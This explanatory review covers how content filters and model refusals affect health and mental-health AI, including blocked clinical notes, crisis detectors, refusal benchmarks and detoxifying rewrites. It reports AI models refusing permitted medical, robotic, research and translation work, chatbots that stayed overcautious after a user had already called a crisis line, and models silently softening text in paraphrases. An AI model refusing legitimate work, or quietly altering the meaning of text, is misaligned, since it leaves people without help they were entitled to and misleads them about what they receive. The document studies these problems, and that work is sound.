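Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to find self-harm in 1,000 notes. In this invented example, 100 notes record self-harm, and the filter blocks 40 of them and 9 others:

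| | Self-harm | No self-harm | Total | Share with self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Blocked | 40 | 9 | 49 | 82% |
| Analysed | 60 | 891 | 951 | 6.3% |

Fewer than 5% of the notes are missing, but the measured prevalence of self-harm falls from 10% to 6.3%, even if the model correctly classifies every note it receives. If staff had counted by hand the year before, the hospital might conclude that self-harm had dropped by more than a third.

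Reporting the number of blocked notes lets readers calculate a range for the true prevalence. It would be 6.0% if none of the 49 blocked notes recorded self-harm, and 10.9% if all of them did. A clinician could find the true figure by reading those 49 notes instead of all 1,000.

Blocked text also complicates comparisons between models. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* used real questions from callers to a clinic. A chatbot on Azure could not answer some of them because of its restricted configuration. Excluding those questions, it was correct 79.2% of the time, against 83.9% for the best chatbot, a much smaller gap than when they were included. A clinic choosing a product should count the unanswered questions, because its patients' questions would go unanswered too, but a researcher comparing the models' knowledge should look at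 the answered ones separately.

Excluding blocked items can leave too few to judge a model by. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to medicine, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 records that got through. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would give one of the strongest models a score near zero, but 14 records are too few to compare it with models that answered nearly all 600.

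Researchers can choose between these methods only if they saved the reason for each failure. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, describes a filter that blocked some biomedical titles but no machine learning titles. The published data list these blocks as generic errors, so other researchers cannot tell them apart from ordinary failures. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends deciding in advance whether to exclude missing outputs or count them as errors. This stops a team from choosing whichever gives the better result, though in the hospital example either choice would understate self-harm.

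### Tests of refusal on health questions

Current models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 answers to open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, nearly all of them in Swahili or Zulu. The test counted only outright refusals with no useful information, so it would have missed any evasive answers.

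In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 conversations about mental health, only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused 3, all about Alzheimer's disease or related topics. These rates are low, but a psychiatric clinic's rate could be higher because a much larger share of its requests would be of the kinds that Opus 5 refused.

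Models may refuse instructions to act more often than they refuse questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Refusal rates were much higher for biology research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not track risk well. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing, which is convenient for researchers but gives little protection against dangerous requests.

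The bioweapons safeguards triggered by "What is protein?" may also explain Fable 5's refusals about Alzheimer's, since much research on the disease concerns proteins. When Anthropic's apps send a flagged question to another model, a doctor asking about a drug may lose little if that model is only slightly weaker. But researchers studying Fable 5 need to record which model wrote each answer, or they may credit Fable 5 with another model's work.

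The risk of a catastrophe can justify broad safeguards, but it doesn't justify blocking a note that a patient denies suicidal thoughts. Self-harm filters are meant to protect people at risk, but in a dictation system the text comes from a clinician, and a missing note could make the patient less safe.

### Running a model inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid the provider's filter by running a model with public weights itself. Privacy is usually the main reason for doing so. Saha and Edgcomb point out that US law gives records of substance use treatment confidentiality protections beyond the general rules for health data.

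In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 to find self-harm in notes from an English mental health service. They ran it on a modest Microsoft cloud machine inside the health service's secure environment. "Local" here means the health service controls the model, even if Microsoft owns the hardware. The notes never went through Microsoft's hosted model service, which applies the content filter.

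On 268 test notes, Gemma identified self-harm with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.91, so it missed about 9% of the notes that recorded self-harm. It sometimes missed a brief mention in a long account of a patient's life, or classified standard risk-assessment wording as an actual act. Precision would probably be lower in routine use because the researchers had selected notes likely to mention self-harm. They recommend that experts review all outputs before operational use.

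Older local models missed more. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (2024), Wiest, Verhees and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2 on a hospital computer in Dresden. The best one found 83% of the suicidal patients in 100 admission notes when its prompt included three examples, but only 43% without examples. The researchers say that 80% accuracy may be enough for assembling a research sample, but that a tool for detecting suicide risk should miss almost nobody.

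Removing a hosted filter also removes its protection. Microsoft's service can block answers that explain suicide methods and detect attempts to make the model break its rules. It can also look for malicious instructions hidden in documents, though that check is off by default. A hospital that runs its own model has to decide which of these checks it still needs.

If the model only fills in a yes-or-no field such as self-harm, and the software rejects any other output, a harmful answer is unlikely to reach anyone. The main danger is then a wrong value in the record, which a content filter wouldn't catch. If the model writes to patients, the hospital needs its own check on the answers. It could run a guard model alongside the local model to tag notes without blocking them. The local model may still refuse some notes because of its own safety training, so the hospital should log refusals and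 have someone read those notes.

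## Filtering messages from people in distress

When people type suicidal thoughts into a chatbot, nobody else may know about them, and a filter can keep even the chatbot from receiving them. This differs from filtering a clinical note such as "patient reports suicidal thoughts", because the clinician who wrote it already knows. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI report that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

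### Promoting self-harm and being at risk

Many filters have a category called "self-harm", but the name covers two tasks. One is to enforce a rule against text that could lead readers to hurt themselves. The other is to notice that the writer is in danger. These invented examples show how far the two can differ:

| Text | Does it promote self-harm? | Is the writer at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A post urging others to starve themselves | Yes | Unclear |
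| "My family would be better off without me" | No | Probably |
| "I found a new home for my dog, and I finally feel calm" | No | Possibly |
| "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" | No | Probably not |

The third message contains no word that would trigger a filter, but *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) lists giving away possessions and sudden calm after depression among the indirect warning signs. Either can have an innocent explanation, so a detector needs the rest of the conversation. The paper's chatbot, Sona, asks a direct safety question when several such signs occur together.

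Published rules mix the task of restricting content that encourages self-harm with the task of recognising people at risk. OpenAI has separate categories for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, for speakers who are harming themselves or intend to, and for instructions. The category for intent comes closest to recognising a person at risk, but someone who says they feel like a burden to their family hasn't stated any intent. Microsoft defines its category by topic, as language about hurting or killing oneself, whoever is speaking. BandLab's *Self-Harm*, a page of rules for a music-making platform, restricts encouragement of suicide as well as explicit plans and suicide notes, which are often the words of a person at risk.

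BandLab has a good reason for this, since other users might imitate what they read. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other readers to protect. The operator still has to stop the model from answering with a suicide method, but removing the user's message is a crude way to do that.

The two tasks also call for different thresholds. Removing a post by mistake silences its writer, so a filter for promotion should require fairly strong evidence. A detector for people at risk can act on much weaker evidence, because showing a helpline number by mistake usually does little harm. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that a chatbot's refusal or other careful answer can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Blocking every flagged answer could therefore remove the message that tells a user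 where to get help.

### What moderation systems flag in therapy

Filters that react to talk of suicide, violence and abuse might make a chatbot useless for therapy. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 258 transcripts of human-to-human counselling through three moderation systems. The counsellor was empathetic and focused on the client's perspective in 154 of them, and mainly gave directions or potentially harmful advice in the other 104.

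OpenAI's service flagged only 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, about nine in ten of them as "Specialized Advice", a category that treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. That category makes sense for a general chatbot with no qualifications, but in a therapy app it flags a counsellor's routine suggestions.

The paper includes part of one flagged conversation, in which the counsellor asks about a client's anger and the client describes pushing an "idiot sister" out of the way. The systems don't show which words triggered a flag, but the insult and the push are the most likely causes, and the client mentioned both in answering the counsellor's question.

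The systems missed far more than they wrongly flagged. Against the researchers' own labels, recall was 0.09 for OpenAI's service, 0.03 for ShieldGemma and 0.34 for Llama Guard. These figures are rough, because they correspond to catching 3, 1 and 12 of 35 harmful items. Llama Guard's other scores imply that it also flagged about 33% of the harmless items, so its higher recall doesn't reflect a better ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones. A small model that the team trained on examples of good and bad counselling reached 0.51, so it still missed about half of the harmful items.

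Llama Guard can't have flagged 28% of all items if it flagged 34% of the harmful ones and 33% of the harmless ones, so the results probably come from different sets of texts. The paper also describes its labels in two ways, as content in OpenAI's categories and as inappropriate replies by therapists. A dismissive reply from a therapist fits none of OpenAI's categories, so recall may be low partly because the service wasn't built to supervise therapists. Either way, the service would seldom interrupt a therapy app that relied on it, but it would also seldom alert the operator to a harmful reply.

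### Judging how serious the risk is

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether moderation scores can tell an operator how urgently to respond. They collected 516 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four levels:

| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide, with no sign that the writer is at risk | 127 | Make resources available |
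| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | 54 | Talk with the person and plan for safety |
| Behavior | Thoughts about methods, access to means, urgency | 123 | Prompt evaluation, limiting access to means |
| Attempt | A recent or ongoing attempt, a goodbye, an immediate plan | 212 | Emergency care |

The team converted the scores from OpenAI's service into levels using cutoffs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The resulting F1 score was 0.725 for attempts but only 0.154 for ideation. The score for attempts overstates the service's accuracy, because the service put too many posts in the top level and labeling every post an attempt would already score 0.58. A second version, which combined three of OpenAI's scores, classified 21 of the 54 ideation posts and 69 of the 123 behavior posts as attempts.

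An operator who trusted these levels would treat many people who need a conversation as emergencies. Krishnan and colleagues warn that this wears out reviewers and can lead to unwarranted involuntary evaluation, which discourages people from seeking help again.

The team also gave the psychiatrist's definitions to general language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.56 across the four levels, compared with 0.40 for the better version of OpenAI's service. The larger Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.52. Haiku cost about a dollar per thousand posts, while OpenAI's service is free. No method scored above 0.33 on ideation.

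OpenAI's service was slightly better than Haiku at simply separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.84. Neither result is impressive, since calling every post serious would score 0.79.

The comparison favours the prompted models in one respect, because the same psychiatrist defined the levels, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt. He wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, which reduces this advantage somewhat. The team never ran the models without his definitions, so the improvement could come from the definitions or from using a general language model.

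A second test used 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some of which expressed happiness, sadness or anger without referring to suicide. OpenAI's F1 for separating serious from milder sentences fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the service rating milder sentences too high, but it must also have missed some serious ones, because labelling every sentence serious would give an F1 of 0.50.

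### A filter designed for crises

The health technology company Verily built a filter specifically to detect mental health crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested this filter and OpenAI's service on 1,800 simulated messages, 900 of them from people in crisis. Verily's filter missed 9 of the crisis messages, while OpenAI's service missed 523. Verily's filter raised 7 false alarms and OpenAI's service raised 1.

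Verily built the filter and the dataset, and its own employees labelled the messages. The crises also included neglect, psychosis and substance misuse, for which OpenAI has no matching category. The recall of OpenAI's filter ranged from 0.10 to 0.92 for single types of crisis, so its 523 misses don't mean that it fails to flag most suicidal messages. The harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis.

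The gap was much smaller on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, which clinicians relabelled. Verily's recall was 0.98 and OpenAI's 0.88. Both filters raised many more false alarms. Verily's flagged 14% of the harmless messages and OpenAI's flagged 10%.

At those rates, if 2% of messages came from people in crisis, only about one in eight of Verily's alerts and one in seven of OpenAI's would be genuine. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people have to check the alerts. A filter this cautious is useful if an alert leads to a helpline number or a human review. If an alert ended the conversation, most of the people cut off would not be in crisis.

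### How Ash responded to messages its classifier missed

Ash is a chatbot built for mental health support. A separate classifier checks users' messages and, when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, displays a banner with crisis resources. It doesn't remove the message, so the chatbot can also respond to it.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 to check how well Ash's chatbot and classifier work together. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 576 at least once. The classifier had caught 300 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed a risk in 45. In 42 of those 45, the chatbot had already given the user the US crisis line number, sometimes with other resources.

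The three exceptions all concerned self-injury without suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, the chatbot calmed an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. That conversation counts as a failure, although it may have helped the user more than a phone number would have.

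Clinicians reviewed another 68 of 10,000 conversations from December. They confirmed a risk in 35, and the chatbot had given crisis information in all 35.

The classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases over the two months. Even if all 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged were genuine, the classifier would have found only 85% of the genuine cases. The chatbot caught most of the cases the classifier missed because it had received the users' words. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag it, but the chatbot understood and gave crisis resources.

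Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, Ash's developer, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them. Clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many cases both systems missed. Giving a helpline number is also a low standard for a good response. Still, unlike most tests of such systems, the study used real conversations.

### How an earlier filter hides missed messages

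Ash's classifier and chatbot both read the original message. In many pipelines, a general content filter comes first, and a detector for people at risk receives only what gets through. Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Messages showing risk |
|---|---|
| Users send | 1,000 |
| The content filter blocks | 150 |
| The detector receives | 850 |
| The detector catches | 765 |

Of the 1,000 messages that people in distress sent, the filter blocked 150, and the detector caught 765 of the remaining 850. The detector's recall is therefore 90%, but the whole pipeline's recall is 76.5%. When a filter blocks messages before a detector, the pipeline's recall is the share that gets through multiplied by the detector's recall, here 0.85 × 0.90. Testing the detector again would not reveal the problem, because the blocked messages never reach it.

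If the detector would also have caught 90% of the 150 blocked messages, the filter prevents 135 alerts. The real number may be higher, up to all 150, because a filter that reacts to explicit words tends to block the clearest messages, which are the easiest to detect.

The operator can avoid this by giving the detector the original text. Another solution is to treat every block for self-harm as an alert. The pipeline would then raise an alert for 915 of the 1,000 messages, slightly more than the 900 that the detector would catch by itself. Strict filtering therefore doesn't have to make detection worse, as long as somebody acts on the block. But whoever receives such an alert also needs the original message to judge how urgent it is.

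### What users say about being cut off

In early 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who used chatbots, mostly one called Pi, for their mental health (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024). Most said safety measures, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals, had disrupted conversations they otherwise found comforting.

Li, an 18-year-old in Britain, said that being rejected after showing strong emotion felt like "you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, from the Czech Republic, told her chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept referring her back to professionals. She had to argue with it before it would comfort her.

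A.D., a 25-year-old American, didn't understand why a system had flagged his message, and he began to avoid subjects like the one he had raised. If users learn not to mention suicidal thoughts, those thoughts won't appear in any log, and even a perfect detector later in the pipeline will miss them.

Siddals and colleagues write that rejection by safety measures was the closest their participants came to describing harm. This is weak evidence that chatbots rarely do worse things, because the participants volunteered, mostly had milder conditions and generally liked their chatbots. Someone a chatbot had seriously harmed would be unlikely to appear in such a sample.

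Some newer models hardly ever refuse to respond to people in distress. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected 9% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini did so for at most 7%, and the other five models rarely refused.

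To look for the cause, the team also compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any about suicide, and calculated the average difference. This difference also predicted which posts from distressed people the model would refuse. The model may therefore partly treat a person who mentions suicide like someone asking for help with a crime.

Making the models refuse less didn't reliably make their answers safer. Suppressing the refusal mechanism in two models made them engage more, but in several cases more of their answers had faults such as ignoring the person's distress or agreeing with harmful beliefs. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts also made them engage more without reliably improving the answers. A protocol developed with clinicians, with instructions for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and suggesting support,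 reduced both refusals and faulty answers. Another language model graded all the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### When chatbots mishandle a crisis

The best argument for strict safeguards is that an unrestricted chatbot can make a crisis worse. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They ran the full set through both the consumer apps and the interface that developers use. Clinicians had previously rated how risky each question would be to answer.

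The chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions 24.8% of the time through the developer interface and 4.6% through the apps. For the next-riskiest questions, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. The apps add safeguards such as moderation rules and extra instructions, though the study can't show which of these caused the difference. A company that builds its own product on the same model may have none of these safeguards unless it adds them.

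A direct answer can be a good one. For questions seeking advice about the asker's own suicidal thoughts, the study counted giving a helpline number as direct and "I cannot help" followed by a referral as indirect. Fewer direct answers are clearly better for dangerous questions about methods, but may be worse for people asking for help.

Chatbots made for mental health have also responded poorly to suicidal messages. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues reviewed 21 of these chatbots in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026). One, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Glasner and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which none handled suicidal thoughts acceptably.

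Some developers take the language model out of the conversation. One system in the review bypasses ChatGPT when it detects suicide or self-harm and sends a prewritten reply with crisis lines. Another, Clare R, directs the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app. The prewritten reply prevents the model from generating a dangerous answer, and may be the right choice for a weak model. Blocking the app also stops the user from adding anything that would show how urgent the situation is.

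### Current practice and law

Several newer systems keep the conversation going but change the response when they detect risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads each message in context, then guides the language model's answer. On another selection from the NVIDIA dataset, it found 88% of the risky messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. It would therefore interfere less often than Verily's filter but miss more risky messages.

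Filtering can be excessive even when clinicians are involved. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety layer based on rules from two clinicians. Only 56 of 500 borderline prompts passed through it unchanged, and the paper concludes that the layer is not ready for users.

After each Sona conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the full transcript and alerts a team of human clinicians if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. In a separate test on labelled dialogues, it flagged all 58 that expressed active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 others.

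In the second phase of the study, 172 of 650 participants triggered an alert, most through a questionnaire and some through what they told the chatbot. Clinicians usually tried to contact them within minutes but reached only 73. Of the 99 they never reached, 55 talked to Sona again. If the alert had locked participants out, those 55 would have lost that contact too. The study doesn't show whether the later conversations helped them.

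According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, guidance from the World Health Organization and the UK government says that such chatbots should detect signs of a crisis, adjust their response to the level of risk and pass high-risk users on to human or emergency support. Most of the chatbots they reviewed had poorly developed procedures for this.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026. Krishnan and colleagues report that operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and refer users who express it to crisis services. Operators must start reporting annually to the state on July 1, 2027. An operator whose filter blocks a message and displays a helpline number may meet the duty to refer. But if the filter discards the message without recording why, the operator will have trouble measuring how many users expressed suicidal thoughts.

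## Replacing or rewriting text after the model has answered

A filter can replace the model's answer with a stock reply, which is a fixed text such as a prewritten crisis message. Operators can use stock replies on any topic. A filter can also keep the answer but rewrite it in milder words. Unlike blocking, both methods give the reader a complete reply.

A reader may recognise a stock reply by its generic wording, especially the second time it appears, but can't recover the answer it replaced. A rewrite that softens the answer is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot writes "This contract is a scam, don't sign it" and a filter changes this to "This contract may contain some unfavourable terms". The reader gets a relevant answer and has no reason to suspect that a clearer one existed.

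### Telling patients to contact their provider

Ohio State's Wexner Medical Center postpones around 20% of its colonoscopies and endoscopies because patients haven't followed the preparation instructions. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants that answer questions about these instructions, with models also playing the patients.

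The team then tried a filter on the saved conversations. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each answer with the instructions. If the model judged an answer incorrect, the filter replaced it with a message telling the patient to contact their provider. Medical raters had already checked the original answers, so the team could calculate how many errors remained.

| Model | Answers with errors, before | After | Harmful answers, before | After |
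|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 31.9% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 21.9% | 12.2% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.2% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| o3 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

The filter helped the weakest model most. For o3, it removed 3 of 15 answers with errors and only 1 of 10 harmful ones.

These rates don't include needless referrals, the filter's main drawback, because the study doesn't count them as errors. On 252 answers that experts had rated, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.58. That works out to 41 flagged answers, including 23 that were wrong and 18 that the experts found acceptable. Some of the 18 had small faults, such as putting Tylenol in the wrong class of painkiller.

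As the model improves, the filter replaces more answers for each error it removes. Across all the simulated conversations, DeepSeek-R1 judged 38% of Mistral Large's answers to be incorrect, and 9% of o3's. At those rates, the filter would have replaced about 96 of the 251 Mistral answers in the table to remove 53 errors, and about 21 of the 231 o3 answers to remove 3.

Kaumenova and colleagues conclude that such a filter would probably be counterproductive with real patients. They cite earlier research in which automated reminders stopped improving preparation when the system couldn't answer questions.

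A patient would also struggle to notice the filter. The assistant is supposed to refer patients to their provider when the instructions don't cover a question, such as whether the laxative will irritate ulcerative colitis. A patient who asks about spinach and gets the same referral can't tell whether the instructions don't cover spinach or a filter removed the answer. Different wording for filtered answers would at least let patients tell the two cases apart.

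### How software makes text milder

Researchers use the term "detoxification" for the automatic rewriting of offensive text. They mostly develop it for social media posts, but Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, also suggest using it to catch abusive words from customer service chatbots.

The simplest systems delete words on a list. Others learn from toxic sentences paired with neutral versions, or follow a prompt that includes a few such pairs. A system can also write many versions and choose among them. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Tatar, a language spoken mainly in Russia. Tatoxa generates 180 versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combined score for neutrality and similarity to the original.

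*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between text detoxification systems in 15 languages. The organisers asked the writers of the neutral versions to reword offensive parts and delete them only as a last resort. In a Spanish example, a remark that the country is going to shit becomes a statement that things are going very badly there.

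The competition scores each rewrite from 0 to 1 for toxicity (with 1 the best), similarity and fluency, multiplies the three scores, and averages the products over all sentences. To measure similarity, a model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 if the model treats the sentences as similar in meaning. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, gives the weights:

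similarity = 0.4 × cos(original, rewrite) + 0.6 × cos(human version, rewrite)

A rewrite with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original and 0.90 to the human version gets a similarity score of 0.86. If its toxicity score is 1 and its fluency score is 0.80, its joint score is about 0.69.

Because the human version counts for more than the original, a system is rewarded for losing whatever the human writer lost. In the French data, a language model compared 600 human rewrites with their originals and found the same content in 10.8%, a slight change of tone in 61.6%, reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%, and some or all of the content missing in 3.3%. Dementieva and colleagues regard this as strong preservation, which is reasonable for a forum that wants calmer discussions. But a company reading complaints may need to know how angry the customer is. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment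 Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) treats anger and sarcasm as part of the meaning and provides 1,556 rewrites that remove the abuse but keep the emotion.

Including the human version doesn't always make the measure more accurate. Protasov and colleagues compared several measures with human judgments in nine languages. In five of the languages, similarity to the original alone matched the judgments better than the weighted formula did. The judges only had to say whether the meaning was the same, so even a measure that matched them perfectly might miss a loss of intensity.

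Deletion can do well on these scores. In tests by Alimova and colleagues, simple deletion had a joint score of 0.579 on the competition's 600 Tatar sentences, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.562) and GPT-5 Chat (0.539). The language models removed more toxicity but changed more of the remaining text. On 701 new sentences, both models beat deletion, and Tatoxa had the highest score of any automatic system on both sets. The researchers suspect that large models have limited knowledge of Tatar slang, so these results are weak evidence about English. Deletion also has an advantage on similarity because it leaves every other word in place.

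The competition covers only sentences that somebody could rewrite. For the Japanese data, the annotator went through 3,488 sentences to find 600, and most of the rest were toxic throughout. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o mini, which was used to write neutral versions, could not rephrase some of the texts. A filter that must always return a milder version will therefore sometimes have to change the meaning.

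### A grievance that disappears

*Text Detoxification* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to remove toxic content while preserving the original meaning and tone. One of its examples accuses the Catholic Church of being "more welcoming of the unrepentant, serial rapist than a married homosexual". The answer given is "The church is full of unrighteous people".

The original accuses the church of tolerating rapists while rejecting gay couples. The rewrite mentions neither, so a reader could take it as a general remark about sinners. The original contains no swear words, and "rapist" and "homosexual" name what the writer is complaining about. A model trained on this example may learn to remove accusations along with insults.

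A careful rewrite can keep more of the meaning. *AraDetox* (2026), a collection of detoxified Arabic texts, turns "No, you are the dog, you pig" into a statement that the other person is the one behaving unacceptably. This keeps the criticism and the sense that the writer is answering an accusation. It no longer shows that the writer was abusive, which hardly matters to someone following the argument but is important to a moderator.

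*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current methods can also suppress dialect and expressions of identity. It calls for tests that measure how well style and cultural content survive, as well as how much toxicity falls.

### Softening without a filter

A language model can soften text without being asked to. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 23,347 sentences containing slurs or other sensitive expressions and asked it only to paraphrase them, three times each. One paraphrase changed the greeting "Hey, Faggot" to "Hello, individual".

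Ten language experts, who didn't know which sentences were paraphrases, rated a sample of sentences on a scale from formal to taboo. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% had become informal. The model openly refused 232 of 70,041 requests, so an operator who counted refusals would have missed nearly all of the change.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to the training that makes models polite and harmless. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a model without that training, or paraphrases by people, who might also choose milder words. Newer models may behave differently.

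In translation, blocking by a filter is easier to spot. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%, all involving subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives. The filter allowed the sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but blocked its translation into Czech.

Refusals by the model itself look different, because the model writes a refusal in place of the translation. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) describes tests in which Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some social media posts. It refused up to 8% of them when the instructions asked it to preserve profanity, so a user who asks for a faithful translation may not get a translation at all.

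Such refusals also affect later steps. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes pipelines that translate posts into English so that an English toxicity classifier can score them. If the translation model refuses to translate the most abusive posts, the classifier never receives them. Further training on translation eliminated the refusals in the samples tested, which suggests that the refusals came from the model's safety training and not from a separate filter.

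Dedicated translation systems seem to soften text less. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared toxicity scores before and after translation and concluded that the systems it tested reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. However, the comparison mainly tests for translations that are more toxic than the original, so it could miss individual sentences that became milder.

Some tests can't detect softening. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) describes a filter that removed 185 short examples for offensive content, along with dozens of longer conversations, before the researchers compared systems. The filter keeps abuse out of the published data but also removes the sentences most likely to lose their force in translation.

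There is less evidence on summaries. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, the models that toned down toxic comments also refused some of them outright. An operator who finds summaries of angry calls too mild should first run the same model without the filter. If the summaries stay mild, the softening comes from the model, and changing the filter's settings won't help.

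### Letting readers choose what to change

Softening is easier to defend when the reader has asked for it. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a browser extension called DIY-MOD that changes posts according to each user's description of what distresses them. It can blur or rewrite text and alter parts of images, but it marks every post it has changed, and other readers still see the original.

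The researchers interviewed 12 people who were distressed by content that platforms often have no reason to remove. One man recovering from binge-eating disorder wanted to see his friends' social lives but not the food in nearly every photo. He had already blocked several friends' accounts. A filter that removed the posts would also have cut him off from his friends' social lives, whereas DIY-MOD can obscure the food and leave the friends visible.

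In two later studies, users reported a greater sense of control and safety. But rewriting helps less when the whole subject is distressing. One veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder was triggered by any political content, and removing the politics from a political post leaves little to read.

Protasov and colleagues similarly want detoxified versions to appear as suggestions, with the final decision left to the writer. The writer is also best placed to notice when a suggestion leaves out their point.

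### Protecting moderators from what they read

Reading abuse all day can cause burnout and post-traumatic stress, so moderators have good reason to want milder text. But they also have to decide whether the original breaks the rules. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could protect moderators without making their decisions worse.

Eighty people in South Korea, 11 of whom had worked as moderators, each judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group read the originals. For the others, software hid the target of the comment, replaced offensive expressions with milder ones, or did both and let participants click to see the original words. In one comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", the milder version used "embarrassing moment" instead.

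| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 79% | 62% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| Offensive expressions softened | 80% | 67% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with originals available | 79% | 71% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and in hateful comments deleted were not statistically significant. With only 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points in either direction. The researchers also chose the best paraphrases by hand, so a live system would probably distort more comments.

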